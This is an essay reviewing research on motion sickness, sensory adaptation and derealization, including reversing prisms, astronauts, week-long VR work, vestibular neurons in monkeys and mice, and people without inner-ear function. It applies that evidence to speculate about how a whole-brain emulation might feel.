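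The psychologist George Stratton did the classic experiments of this kind in the 1890s, when he wore lenses that turned his view upside down for days and gradually learned to get about. In the 1970s, Gonshor and Melvill Jones had volunteers wear left-right reversing prisms and measured the reflex in darkness, where the eyes had nothing to follow. The reflex first became much weaker, and in people who wore the prisms for weeks, it began to turn the eyes the other way. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* lists such prisms among the things the reflex can adapt to.

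Wearers of reversing goggles commonly feel sick at first. Lackner argues more generally that motion sickness can persist until people learn a new way to control their head and eyes, which would explain why the nausea and the blurred view tend to occur together. A conflict this large evidently need not be permanent, and a picture that lags by a tenth of a second requires only a small correction by comparison.

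### The first days in space

Astronauts supply a much larger sample. In orbit, the semicircular canals work as they do on Earth, but the otolith organs no longer register which way is down, so tilting the head produces half the usual signal. Between 60 and 80 percent of astronauts get sick, according to *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings*. The symptoms are worst in the first 72 hours and sometimes last up to a week. *Cleared for Launch* (2026) gives a typical recovery time of 48 to 72 hours. Astronauts who return to Earth often become sick again, with nausea and poor balance, because they have adapted to weightlessness.

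Some cases are worse than average. *A Case Study of Severe Space Motion Sickness* (Reschke, Wood and Clément, 2018) describes a crew member who became severely ill immediately after launch and remained so for several days.

Nine astronauts on the Skylab space station who had easily become sick on Earth when they tilted their heads in a rotating chair were completely immune in orbit, mostly because of weightlessness rather than adaptation. Doctors had postponed the test until the sixth day for fear of making them ill, so the astronauts had had time to adapt. But when Lackner and Graybiel later repeated the test in aircraft that fly in arcs to produce short spells of weightlessness, the tilts became less sickening as soon as weightlessness began, much too quickly for learning. Lackner suggests that without gravity, the brain no longer adds up the canals' signals into a sense of having turned.

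The astronauts' return is better evidence. *Back to the future*, which revisits the Skylab data, reports that for several weeks after landing they remained less susceptible to motion sickness than before the flight, even though they were back in Earth's gravity.

An emulated person whose balance signal left out gravity would experience something like an astronaut's first week in space. The comparison is imperfect because her simulated feet would still press on the floor and her body would still fall.

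### A working week in a headset

The headset experiments with a measured delay lasted minutes, but in *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2022) had university staff do their normal jobs in a headset for five days, eight hours a day. The same people also worked for a week at an ordinary desk, with the same keyboard and a screen of the same apparent size and low resolution. Half used the headset first. *Video Analysis of Behavioral Patterns During Prolonged Work in VR* (2023), a follow-up based on recordings of the participants, calls the 2022 study the longest of its kind so far.

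Of the 18 people who started, two gave up on the first day in the headset. One had regular migraines, and the weight of the headset set off an attack. The other became anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two hours. The results below cover the 16 who finished.

| Measure | Headset | Desk | Course over the five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator sickness (the Navy's questionnaire) | 34.3 | 9.2 | Slight fall in the headset, not reliably faster than at the desk |
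| Visual fatigue | 1.61 | 1.09 | Fell reliably faster in the headset |
| Anxiety | 5.3 | 2.4 | No reliable difference in trend |
| Negative mood | 12.0 | 11.1 | No reliable difference in trend |
| Task load | 46.5 | 34.4 | Gap did not change reliably |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 2.5 | Gap did not change reliably |
| Wellbeing (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.3 | Gap did not change reliably |
| Productivity, self-rated (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.9 | Gap did not change reliably |
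| Flow, or absorption in the work | 4.1 | 4.8 | Gap did not change reliably |
| Usability | 54.7 | 73.9 | Gap did not change reliably |

Sickness scores were significantly higher in the headset than at the desk on all five days. Visual fatigue fell by about 0.07 points a day in the headset and 0.01 at the desk. If both trends were linear, the gap in visual fatigue shrank from 0.64 points on the first day to 0.40 on the last. At that rate, it would have taken nearly seven more working days to close.

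This result is surprising compared with the rotating room at Pensacola. Men who were vomiting there on the first day were well by the fourth, yet people who sat and read a virtual screen still had high sickness scores on Friday.

One likely reason is that the office workers took the headset off. They wore it for less than 40 of the week's 168 hours, and every evening their old expectations were correct again. The men in the rotating room had to stay motionless whenever it stopped, so that they would not get used to normal movement again.

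Another reason is that the questionnaire also counts fatigue, headache, eyestrain and blurred vision. Eleven of the 16 participants complained about comfort, mainly the headset's weight and its pressure on the face, which adapting to sensory conflict would not relieve. Participants also looked at a stationary screen most of the time, so a delayed image had little chance to cause conflict. The high scores on Friday therefore do not show that people fail to adapt to sensory conflict.

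Scores were already higher at the start of the day, before anyone started work. Symptoms may have carried over from the day before, but people filled in the questionnaire on the virtual screen, so they were already wearing the headset.

Biener and colleagues saw many of the measures improve within a day or two, but could not tell whether people's brains had adapted or whether they had merely overcome low expectations. Five participants said they had got used to the headset, though one of them also described 45 minutes of high performance followed by three hours of headache. After the week ended, one participant felt dizzy and sleepy for about two hours, and another sometimes felt during the weekend as if she were still wearing the headset.

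Other long exposures were single sessions. Biener and colleagues mention a study in which 27 people worked for eight hours in a virtual office, with no significant difference in nausea or eyestrain compared with a real office. Two people who wore headsets for twelve hours had mild symptoms, and one man worked, ate and slept in virtual reality for 24 hours. An emulation would have no break in the evenings, so its exposure would be more like that of a resident of the rotating room than that of an office worker in a headset.

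### Drowsiness that outlasts nausea

Some symptoms outlast the nausea. Lackner describes the sopite syndrome, a form of motion sickness marked by heavy drowsiness and lasting fatigue. People become bored, apathetic and irritable, stop taking the initiative, and may seem to change in personality. The syndrome can follow a short, violent exposure or a long, gentle one, and can last for hours or days, or longer if the exposure continues. It sometimes appears without nausea.

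Because its symptoms are ordinary, people easily blame them on a bad night's sleep or a dull job. Frequent yawning may be an early sign. Laboratory studies have not found that people with this drowsiness fall asleep any faster, so it seems to differ from lack of sleep.

The Navy's questionnaire is not well suited to detecting sopite syndrome. Kennedy and colleagues kept fatigue and difficulty concentrating but dropped boredom. That was sensible if people were bored only by the session itself, but if some of the boredom came from mild sopite syndrome, the questionnaire omits one of the syndrome's main symptoms.

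Guedry noticed that his second group of four became less enthusiastic towards the end of their twelve days and said they would not volunteer again, although the first group would have. He did not know why. The rotation may have caused apathy, or the cause may have been spending twelve days in a small round room answering questions. In Biener's study, seven people said they were tired in the headset and only two at the desk, though the main reason seemed to be the change from their usual schedule.

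This could be the hardest symptom to recognise in an emulation. Suppose the emulated woman no longer feels sick after a week but has become listless and takes no interest in her work. Her makers might conclude that the scan had missed something or that she was depressed about her situation. She might also be less likely to complain, because loss of initiative is part of the syndrome. This is an inference from the human symptoms, and nobody knows how much those symptoms depend on parts of the body that a simulation might omit.

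### People who do not adapt

Lackner says that most people get less sick each time they are exposed to the same motion, but that some become more sensitive and fall ill sooner. He and his colleagues attribute the differences between people to how strongly they react, how fast they adapt, and how fast their symptoms fade. The first two vary about tenfold and the third about a hundredfold. Multiplying these ranges gives a 10,000 to 1 range in susceptibility, although that figure assumes that the same person can be at the extreme on all three.

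The earlier model of accumulating sickness can include the speed of learning. Suppose that the conflict shrinks as e^(−t/L), where L is the time the brain needs to learn most of the new rule. If symptoms fade much faster than the brain learns, the level of sickness follows the conflict down:

n(t) ≈ n₀ e^(−t/L)

Here n₀ is the level the sickness would reach without any learning. The sickness falls below the nausea threshold, N, after a time L × ln(n₀/N).

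| Person | n₀/N | L | Days until the nausea ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 20 | 1 day | 3 |
| Ten times as sensitive | 200 | 1 day | 5 |
| Learns ten times more slowly | 20 | 10 days | 30 |
| Does not learn | 20 | infinite | never |

I have chosen nothing here to fit data except the three days in the first row, which match the rotating room.

 The other numbers are invented, but they illustrate that slow learning prolongs the sickness far more than high sensitivity does.

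Some people remain susceptible to motion sickness for decades. *Relief of long-standing severe motion sickness following stellate ganglion block* (Liu and Duricka, 2026) describes a 68-year-old man whom air and sea travel had incapacitated for about 28 years. An injection near a nerve cluster in his neck, given for chronic pain, apparently cured him. This is a single case, and he travelled only occasionally, returning home between trips. He might have adapted if he had been forced to live on a ship.

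### What the brain needs in order to adapt

Guedry took two conditions for adaptation from experiments with distorting goggles. The relation between movement and sensation must be consistent, and people must move actively. The rotating room met both conditions. Its effects were bizarre, but the same head tilt always produced the same false sense of tumbling. When experimenters made the distortion inconsistent, people could not adapt to it.

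Later work complicates the condition about consistency. In *Central Adaptation to Repeated Galvanic Vestibular Stimulation* (2014), Dilda, Morris and colleagues passed an irregular electric current through the balance organs of ten people for ten minutes a week. The current badly upset their balance at first, but after seven or eight weeks they stood as steadily with it as they originally had without it, and they still could six months later. It still moved their eyes as much as it had at the start. They could not have learned to predict an irregular signal, so they had probably learned to rely less on their balance organs. That works for standing upright, where the eyes and feet can take over. The experiment does not show that it would stop nausea, or that anyone could learn to ignore a faulty signal from the eyes.

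Active movement also seems to matter less than Guedry thought. Lackner points out that the classic experiments gave active and passive participants tasks that were not equally demanding, and that the difference between the groups mostly disappears when the tasks are. People adapt quickly when they try to hit a target with a disturbed arm movement, but learn little when they merely repeat the movement. In another experiment, one person steered a rotating device with a handle while a passenger rested a hand on a second handle linked to the first. The passenger got no sicker than the driver, presumably because the linked handle let the passenger anticipate each movement.

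People can adapt to a constant false signal without moving. The strong magnet of an MRI scanner pushes steadily on the fluid of the inner ear and makes people feel that they are turning. *Visual Fixation and Continuous Head Rotations Have Minimal Effect on Set-Point Adaptation* reports that people adapted to this equally well in darkness, with a full view, and while turning their heads. But if a fault appears only during movement, the person has to move before the brain has anything to learn from, and those same movements cause the sickness.

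The remaining condition is that the brain must be able to change, which is so obvious in people that experimenters rarely mention it. Lackner describes the cerebellum as the part that builds and updates predictions of what a movement will feel like, and this updating depends on plasticity, the lasting change of connections between neurons. People also have to retain what they have learned. *The Neurovestibular Challenges of Astronauts and Balance Patients* warns that training against motion sickness loses its effect after a long break.

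### How an emulation could fail to adapt

A healthy person in a constant sensory conflict usually feels well within days. An emulation with a faithful brain and a constant fault should also recover within days, measured in emulated time. At a hundred times normal speed, three bad days would pass in 43 minutes of real time, and her makers could miss them. At one-tenth speed, they would last a month.

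An emulation could also lack the conditions for adaptation in ways that a person never does. The cases below are inferences from the human evidence.

The errors in her senses might keep changing. If a new version of the body software altered the calibration of her inner ear every week, and she needed three days to adapt, she would be sick for three days out of seven. If the calibration changed every day, she would hardly ever be well. Dilda's results suggest that she might eventually learn to disregard the unreliable sense. People have also learned to switch between a rotating and a stationary room, which suggests that she could cope with a few versions that kept returning. Irregular jitter in her vision would be harder to cope with, because she could not ignore her eyes as easily as her inner ear.

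Her learning might be frozen. The brain model in Eon's fly largely leaves out learning, and engineers might do the same in a human emulation to save computing power or keep it stable. Her brain would keep expecting the body it had before the scan, so every turn of her head would conflict with that expectation as much as the first. In the model above, L would be infinite and the sickness would stay at n₀. She would probably also be unable to form lasting memories, so she could not report how long she had felt sick.

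A partial failure might be crueller. If the makers got plasticity right in the areas that store memories but wrong in the cerebellum, she would remember every day of a sickness that never improved. They could easily check for this by slightly enlarging her view, as magnifying lenses do, and measuring whether her eyes gradually began to move faster when she turned her head. If her eyes did not adjust, she would be unlikely to adapt to other faults.

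Her makers might also restore her to the same saved state every eight hours, perhaps to give her the same task again. With L at one day, her sickness would fall only from 20 times the threshold to 14 times before each reset returned it to 20. Each run would contain at most eight hours of sickness, but she would never reach the third day.

Saving her state after she had adapted would avoid this, as long as she always returned to the same faulty body. If an engineer had repaired the fault in the meantime, she would wake up with corrections for a fault that no longer existed, like the men who had just left the rotating room. If her makers started a thousand copies from the original scan, each would have to get through the first three days.

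## Mice with a blocked pathway and people without inner-ear function: what happens when the signal is removed

The makers of an emulation might want to spare every new copy those three days by removing whatever makes it sick, but first they would have to find it. Kathleen Cullen and her colleagues have recorded from monkey neurons that behave much as conflict theory requires, although critics of the theory had objected that nobody could measure what a brain expects.

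### Neurons that respond to unexpected motion

Some of these neurons lie in the vestibular nuclei, and others in the rostral fastigial nucleus, a cluster of cells deep in the cerebellum that sends signals to the vestibular nuclei. Brooks and Cullen (2013), in *The primate cerebellum selectively encodes unexpected self-motion*, reported that the cerebellar neurons respond mainly to head motion the animal did not produce. Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, then tested what happens when a monkey's own movements stop going as planned.

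When the experimenters turned the monkeys, the average cerebellar neuron fired an extra 0.35 impulses a second for every degree per second of head speed. When the monkeys turned their own heads between two targets, the figure was 0.10. A motor then resisted the head, so that the first turns were much slower than the monkeys intended. The neurons immediately responded almost as strongly as they had to passive motion, at 0.28. Over about 50 turns, the monkeys learned to push harder, their heads returned to nearly normal speed, and the response fell to 0.09. Neurons in the vestibular nuclei changed in the same way. If the motor then did not resist on a single turn, the head turned too fast and the full response returned.

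At ten turns a minute, the emulated woman would make 50 turns in five minutes, but she might not get used to a late picture in that time. Unlike a monkey that cancels resistance by pushing harder, she could not make the picture arrive on time by changing her movements. People can partly learn to expect a delay, however. In *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*, people kept their balance while the experimenters delayed their body movements relative to the muscle commands that caused them. Longer delays weakened the muscles' response to balance signals and made people notice more unexpected movements. After training with a 400-millisecond delay, the response partly recovered.

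The monkeys' neurons do not encode the conflict simply as c(t) = s(t) − ŝ(t). The table compares this formula with the signal of one cerebellar neuron, using the neuron's measured sensitivities and the head speeds from the same experiment.

| Movement | Head speed (degrees a second) | Conflict by the formula | Approximate response (extra impulses a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turn | 173 | 0 | 9 |
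| First turns against the motor | 64 | 64 − 173 = −109 | 28 |
| Motor unexpectedly off after learning | 281 | 281 − 161 = 120 | 121 |

The two surprises are about equally large, but the neuron responds four times as strongly to the second. Once a movement is unexpected, the neuron responds to all of it, including the part the brain predicted. Emulation developers could still detect conflict from such neurons, but only by comparing their firing with the head's actual speed.

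The prediction seems to come from Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellum's surface. *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information* describes recordings of these cells while two monkeys tried to move their heads and could not, which separated the command from the movement. A model that combined about 40 of the cells accounted for the weakened response in the vestibular pathway. Other parts of the cerebellum keep the unaltered signal. *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula* reports that Purkinje cells in the nodulus and uvula respond to a head movement in the same way whether the animal moves its own head or something else moves it.

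The monkey experiments measured neurons and head movements, not sickness, and those neurons help control posture. Discover Magazine's *A sensory conflict may be what causes motion sickness* describes a test in people that gives a more direct link. Volunteers went through the same motion each time while an electric current altered the signals from their balance organs. A current designed to relieve the sickness reduced it by 26 percent, and one designed to aggravate it increased symptoms by 56 percent.

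### Switching neurons on and off in mice

In *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion-induced malaise*, Machuca-Márquez, Sánchez-Benito and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons through which motion causes illness. They put each mouse in a small tube and spun it fast enough to produce four times the force of gravity, for four minutes with a short stop after each minute.

Mice cannot vomit or say whether they feel sick, so the experimenters measured how much the mice moved, how much they ate, their body temperature, and whether they later avoided sugar water they had drunk around the time of the spin. Animals commonly avoid a taste they associate with feeling ill.

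The experimenters silenced groups of neurons by using a virus to give them an artificial receptor, then injecting a drug that acts on it. They activated neurons by making them light-sensitive and shining a laser on them through an optical fibre. They worked mainly on the excitatory neurons of the vestibular nuclei, more than 60 percent of which make cholecystokinin (CCK), a signalling molecule also used in the gut.

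| Treatment | Movement | Eating | Body temperature | Avoidance of the sugar water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | Less | Less | Up to 4°C lower | Yes |
| Spin with the excitatory neurons silenced | No drop | No drop | Smaller fall | No |
| Excitatory neurons activated, no spin | Less | None for 30 minutes | Up to 3°C lower | No |
| CCK neurons activated, no spin | Less | None for 35 minutes | About 4.5°C lower | Yes |
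| Spin after a drug that blocks one type of CCK receptor | No drop | | | No |

Silencing the excitatory neurons therefore prevented most of the spin's effects, and activating them produced most of those effects in mice that had not been spun. But activation did not produce taste avoidance, the closest of the four measures to nausea. A separate group of mice fed normally when offered a chocolate-flavoured liquid after the same activation. Machuca-Márquez and colleagues concluded that the mice were able to eat but had lost the motivation to eat plain food. This is evidence against strong nausea, since a nauseated person would probably refuse the chocolate too.

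Activating the CCK neurons produced all four effects. Silencing them before spinning the mice could not show whether the sickness depends on these neurons, because the mice moved less even before the spin and could not move at all afterwards. Nearly half of the CCK neurons are inhibitory, so silencing the whole group removes both excitation and inhibition. Devazepide, a drug that blocks a CCK receptor, prevented both the drop in movement and the taste avoidance without slowing the mice beforehand. Dimenhydrinate, a common travel-sickness drug, prevented the drop in movement only at a dose that slowed the mice before the spin.

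All four measures are indirect, since a frightened or injured mouse may also stop moving and eating. Machuca-Márquez and colleagues point out that they did not look for the facial signs of disgust that rodents show, so their mice may have avoided the sugar water without finding it unpleasant. They also could not rule out that activating the neurons upset the animals' balance, which then caused the other effects. The title of the journal version, *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion sickness-like behavior in mice* (2023), no longer includes "malaise".

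The spin was also a violent stimulus, very different from a picture that arrives a tenth of a second late. The experiment shows that certain vestibular neurons can cause something like motion sickness, but not that a small conflict between sight and balance would activate them.

### The route to nausea

CCK neurons in the vestibular nuclei send fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for signals from the internal organs. Some neurons there make a substance called CGRP and are involved in malaise and in learning to avoid tastes. About a quarter of these neurons were active after the mice were spun. Devazepide halved that share but had no significant effect on the number of active neurons in the vestibular nuclei. The drug therefore seems to act after the motion signal has reached the brain, but Machuca-Márquez and colleagues gave it to the whole body, so its effect on CCK receptors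 in the gut may have contributed.

When the experimenters activated only the fibres that run to the parabrachial nucleus, the mice cooled down and avoided the sugar water but moved and ate as usual. The loss of appetite and the lack of movement must depend on other connections or on a stronger signal. One candidate is the nucleus of the solitary tract, which receives signals from both the CCK neurons and the internal organs. Motion that provokes sickness also activates the area postrema, a brainstem region that detects toxins in the blood, and parts of the amygdala and hypothalamus.

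A model of the cortex alone would lack nearly all of this route. If it reported nausea, that might come from memories of seasickness, but not from a balance signal.

A whole-brain emulation without a simulated gut would still have the direct route from the inner ear to the parabrachial nucleus, which bypasses the stomach. This makes nausea without a stomach more plausible, though the mouse experiments do not prove it. The mice had stomachs, and activating their neurons may have disturbed digestion, which would have sent further signals to the brain. An emulation without a gut would lack those signals.

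Leaving out chemical signals such as CCK could matter more. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not which signalling molecules they release or how far those molecules spread. An emulation without working CCK receptors might resemble a mouse on devazepide, whose vestibular neurons respond to motion but whose behaviour hardly changes. CCK neurons also release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, so some of the malaise might remain. If the makers also omitted hormones and the control of body temperature, the emulation could not cool down as the mice did, so researchers could not judge how it felt from its simulated body temperature.

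### Ten men in a storm

Researchers can't silence a healthy person's vestibular nuclei for an experiment, but they can study people who have lost the use of both inner ears. Kennedy, Graybiel and colleagues took 10 men with this loss to sea with 20 men whose inner ears worked, in *Symptomatology Under Storm Conditions in the North Atlantic in Control Subjects* (1965). The first crossing, from Nova Scotia to the island of St. Pierre, was calm. The group then waited five days for a storm and sailed back in it.

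The ship was a 145-foot wooden tug without stabilisers. In waves of about 40 feet it rolled by more than 40 degrees, and two larger ships in the same storm broke up. Fifteen of the 20 controls vomited, and the other five felt moderately or severely ill. The controls were a fairly resistant group that included two flight surgeons and a pilot who flew the aerobatics in airsickness experiments. Some of the experimenters became too ill to take measurements.

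None of the ten men without inner-ear function vomited. If both groups had been equally prone to vomiting, the chance of all 15 cases falling among the controls would be about 1 in 10,000. Courage can't explain the difference, because the ten men were extremely anxious. They refused to go to bed, secured themselves to chairs and tried to play cards. Many of the controls wrote about their fear only after the sickness had eased.

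The investigators counted none of the ten participants as motion sick, but one had written "slight nausea" on his form. When they questioned him later, he said that it was "cerebral" and not "gastrointestinal". All ten reported drowsiness after two in the morning, which the investigators attributed to the hour. That is probably right, but drowsiness can be the only symptom of motion sickness, so a mild form is hard to exclude.

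Other tests support this result. In the rotating room at Pensacola, the same ten men worked without symptoms at up to 20 turns a minute, twice the speed that made Guedry's men vomit. Kennedy and colleagues also describe a 1931 study by Sjöberg, in which four dogs that had become sick on a crane no longer did so after surgeons removed their inner-ear organs. This study is useful because it compared the same animals before and after surgery.

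### Can they get sick from what they see?

The storm struck at night, when the men could see nothing outside the ship, so their resistance to its motion doesn't show whether a moving picture could make them ill. *Importance of the vestibular system in visually induced nausea and self-vection* (1999) compared 15 people with normal inner ears, 18 who had lost the balance organs on one side and six who had lost them on both. The participants watched a moving scene, sometimes while nodding. When they nodded, nausea was more common in the people with normal inner ears than in either other group.

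When they kept still, everyone strongly felt that they were moving, and the people without balance organs felt it sooner and much more intensely than the others. The illusion of motion is therefore not enough to cause nausea. Conflict theory can explain this. When a healthy person sees the room rotate at 50 degrees a second and feels herself turning, her brain expects a signal of 50 from the semicircular canals but gets 0, so the conflict is −50. After years without the canals, a person's brain expects no signal from them, so the conflict is 0.

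The most important group had only six people, so the study cannot show that visual sickness is impossible without a working inner ear. People with one working inner ear are also a puzzle, because they still have a balance signal that could conflict with what they see.

The explanation suggests that switching off the emulated woman's simulated inner ear would not be enough to protect her, because her brain would still expect its signals. Healthy balance nerves fire steadily even when the head is at rest. If the software held both nerves at that resting rate, they would signal that her head was still even while it turned. In the earlier model of accumulating conflict, a one-second turn at 50 degrees per second would then add 50 degrees of conflict, compared with 10 when the picture is a tenth of a second late.

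If the nerve on only one side stopped signalling, the imbalance would make her feel as if she were constantly turning, even in bed, as it does in people who suddenly lose one inner ear. If both nerves stopped, there would be no such imbalance, but she would still lack signals her brain had always relied on. The men in the storm had lost theirs long before. Sjöberg's dogs suggest that an adult brain can also become resistant to motion sickness, but she might have to go through a bad period first.

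### Blurred vision and poor balance

Without the semicircular canals, the vestibulo-ocular reflex stops. When the emulated woman turned at 50 degrees a second, the view would slip across her retinas at up to that speed, more than ten times the speed at which surroundings start to appear to move. Slower tracking eye movements could make up for some of this. But a late picture causes slip only at the start and end of a turn, whereas a missing reflex causes it throughout. Removing the canals would therefore cure her nausea but worsen her eyesight whenever she moved.

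Scopolamine, a milder treatment for motion sickness, may have a similar drawback. In *No Gain No Pain*, Idoux, Tagliabue and Beraneck (2018) found that both the drug and motion sickness itself weakened the vestibulo-ocular reflex in mice, which keeps vision steady as the head moves. They suggest that the weaker reflex protects the animal from later sickness.

Before the voyage, Kennedy and colleagues also tested the ten men's balance. Nearly all their scores were in the lowest percentile. The exception was a man with a lot of ballet experience, who scored in the middle of the range when walking with his eyes open.

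The velocity storage mechanism, which prolongs the signal from the canals, is separate from the fast three-neuron reflex. *Labyrinthine lesions and motion sickness susceptibility* proposes that sickness builds up when the stored signal and the rotation of the eyes point in different directions, and continues to build for as long as the storage lasts. If so, shortening the storage rather than removing the whole signal might prevent sickness and leave quick eye movements intact. Her sense of turning would fade sooner on a long bend, which seems a minor loss.

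The results in mice given devazepide suggest another place to intervene, after the balance signal has been used to control the eyes and posture. Even there, the circuits do more than signal unexpected motion. Tu, Fang and Yang and their colleagues stopped mice from cooling down during motion by inhibiting the connection between the vestibular nuclei and the parabrachial nucleus. But when they inhibited the vestibular neurons for a long time, the mice no longer became obese on a fattening diet, and their control of blood sugar improved. These effects sound welcome, but whether the makers would be entitled to intervene in this way is a separate question.

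### Feelings of unreality

People with damaged inner ears also report that they or their surroundings feel unreal. One patient with Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder, told researchers "I feel like I'm outside of myself", according to *A neuroscientific account of how vestibular disorders impair bodily self-consciousness*. Patients' reports provide fairly good support for a link between balance and derealization.

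*Depersonalisation/derealisation symptoms in vestibular disease* (Yen Pik Sang, Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues, 2006) compared 50 patients with 121 healthy people, using a 28-item questionnaire with each item rated from 0 to 4. The patients had more symptoms of depersonalisation and derealisation, and more severe ones, according to *Personality changes in patients with vestibular dysfunction*.

They then gave some of the healthy people a caloric test, in which warm or cool water in the ear canal moves the fluid in one semicircular canal. That semicircular canal signals a turn while the eyes, neck and other ear register none. During the test, healthy people had feelings of unreality that they did not normally have, while patients had feelings like those they already knew. This is the most direct evidence so far that sensory conflict can cause derealization, because it does not depend on a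 long illness. However, the test also causes vertigo, which is frightening and may itself have produced some of the symptoms.

The questionnaire makes the results harder to interpret. Patients reported difficulty concentrating and a feeling of walking on shifting ground more often than healthy people did, but someone who is only dizzy could report both without feeling that the world is unreal. Patients also more often reported "body feels strange" and "spaced out", which are closer to depersonalization.

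Healthy people are also a weak comparison, since any long illness might make someone feel detached. Jáuregui-Renaud therefore gave the questionnaire to 40 people with vestibular disease and to two groups who had lost part of another sense, 40 people with hearing loss and a group with disease in both retinas. Her group found the most severe symptoms in people who had lost vestibular function on both sides, and *Anchoring the Self to the Body in Bilateral Vestibular Failure* reports that depersonalization is more common after loss on both sides than on one. Kennedy's ten men had the kind of loss that appears to protect best against seasickness but also goes with the worst derealization. Removing the emulated woman's balance signal might therefore spare her a few days of nausea but leave her with a feeling of unreality that lasts much longer.

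Anxiety could explain part of this pattern. It can cause derealization, and people who keep losing their balance have good reason to be anxious. Jáuregui-Renaud added a short questionnaire about common mental disorders for this reason, and *Influence of Visual and Vestibular Hypersensitivity on Derealization and Depersonalization* (Toupet, Van Nechel and colleagues, 2019) recorded anxiety and depression in 319 people with chronic dizziness. Because such surveys measure everything at about the same time, they can show whether the symptoms occur together but not which came first. *Anxiety Changes Depersonalization and Derealization Symptoms in Vestibular Patients* reports that feelings of unreality decrease over several months after sudden damage to one inner ear. This may be because the brain is adapting to the loss or because the patients are becoming less frightened.

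Abnormal balance signals do not always make people feel more detached, either. Aranda-Moreno, Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues (2019), in *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, gave caloric tests and spins in a chair to 34 people with phantom pain after losing a leg. Both the pain and the feelings of unreality decreased. The experiment had no sham treatment, so expectation may explain the improvement. Another possibility is that a mismatch disturbs people whose sense of their body is accurate but helps those whose sense of it is already wrong.

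A new emulation would have other reasons to be anxious, such as learning that she is an emulation. So if she said in her first week that the room felt flat and far away, her makers could not tell from that alone whether her simulated inner ear was faulty. They could compare its signals with her head movements and, if they found and repaired an error, see whether the feeling faded.

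## Derealization after virtual reality, and virtual worlds with impossible events

Nobody can yet repair an emulated inner ear to test whether a feeling of unreality fades. Virtual reality headsets allow a rough substitute for that test, because people can enter a virtual world and then leave it. Some players have written on internet forums that after using a headset they feel detached from themselves, or that the real world seems strange. Psychiatrists at University Hospital Bonn read such posts and ran a randomized trial to test whether virtual reality caused these feelings.

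### After the headset comes off

In 2010, Aardema and colleagues gave 30 virtual reality users questionnaires about dissociation, a broad term that covers depersonalization, derealization and some lapses of memory and attention. *VR and Reality Dissociation* (Koch, 2022) reports that they found an increase in such experiences. But people can also lose touch with their surroundings while playing on an ordinary screen, so an increase measured only in headset users does not show that the headset caused it.

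Carina Peckmann, Niclas Braun and their colleagues in Bonn therefore compared the two. *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) describes how they randomly assigned 80 people without psychiatric or neurological disorders to play the role-playing game Skyrim for half an hour, 40 in a headset and 40 at a computer screen. The participants filled in a depersonalization questionnaire just before playing, just afterwards, a day later and a week later.

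Symptoms rose in both groups, but more in the headset group. They were mild, below the level that would concern a doctor, and undetectable by the next day. The article quoted in VR Room's *Study shows* (2022) reports no evidence of a long-term effect after a single session.

Nobody questioned the players again until the next day, so the trial cannot show whether the feelings lasted minutes or hours. The best clue comes from *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming* (Gott, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), a study that gave 13 people twelve 45-minute sessions in a headset over four weeks. Several described mild to moderate dissociation that usually lasted one to two hours and then gradually faded. These reports were informal because the experimenters had not planned to measure dissociation.

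A trial of this size could easily miss a rare lasting reaction. If one user in a hundred had symptoms for weeks, there would be a 67 percent chance (0.99^40) that none of the 40 people in the headset group had them.

Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 users online and found no linear link between symptoms and the time they had spent in virtual reality over the previous six months. Symptoms were more common among newer users, younger women, people who had longer sessions, and people who strongly felt that the virtual body was their own. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but people who felt persistently unreal because of virtual reality might have stopped using it and never seen the survey. That could also explain why experienced users had fewer symptoms.

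There is even less evidence about people who are already ill. Lundin, Yeap and Menkes (2023), in *Adverse Effects of Virtual and Augmented Reality Interventions in Psychiatry*, reviewed 73 studies that treated psychiatric patients with headsets. Their tables of side effects do not include derealization, but 45 of the studies did not mention side effects. Another 21 reported none, although five of those described some in their results, mostly cybersickness. *Initial Recommendations for Virtual Reality in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 set of guidelines, still lists depersonalization and dissociation among the unknown long-term risks.

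These studies measured what people felt after leaving a virtual world, or how often regular visitors had symptoms. The emulated woman would be inside hers all the time, so results from half an hour of Skyrim are very weak evidence of how she would feel on her hundredth day.

### Seeing oneself from across the room

*Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation* (van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 25 visitors to a science open day in Oxford. Each visitor sat in a swivel chair and wore a headset that showed live video from a camera three metres in front of them, so they saw themselves as another person in the room would.

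The experimenters then tried to move each visitor's sense of location to the camera. One experimenter spoke into the lens. Another touched the air just below it, where an invisible person's shoulder would be, while a colleague touched the visitor's real shoulder. They also surprised the visitor by throwing a ball at the camera. This took five minutes at most.

The visitors answered 19 questions about dissociation before and after, rating each from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The average answer rose from 0.19 to 0.65. The table gives some of the questions in shortened form.

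| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Does your body feel changed, perhaps unusually large or small? | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Do you feel disconnected from your body? | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Do things seem very real, with a special clarity? | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Do things seem to move in slow motion? | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Do you seem to look at things from outside your body? | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Do things seem unreal, as in a dream? | 0.20 | 0.68 |
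| Does the world look foggy or far away? | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Do you seem to look through a tunnel or a wide-angle lens? | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Some of these answers are accurate, since the visitors had been looking at themselves from outside through a wide-angle lens, and a body three metres away looks small. But that doesn't account for the whole increase, because the average still rises from 0.22 to 0.62 without the five questions that could describe the equipment.

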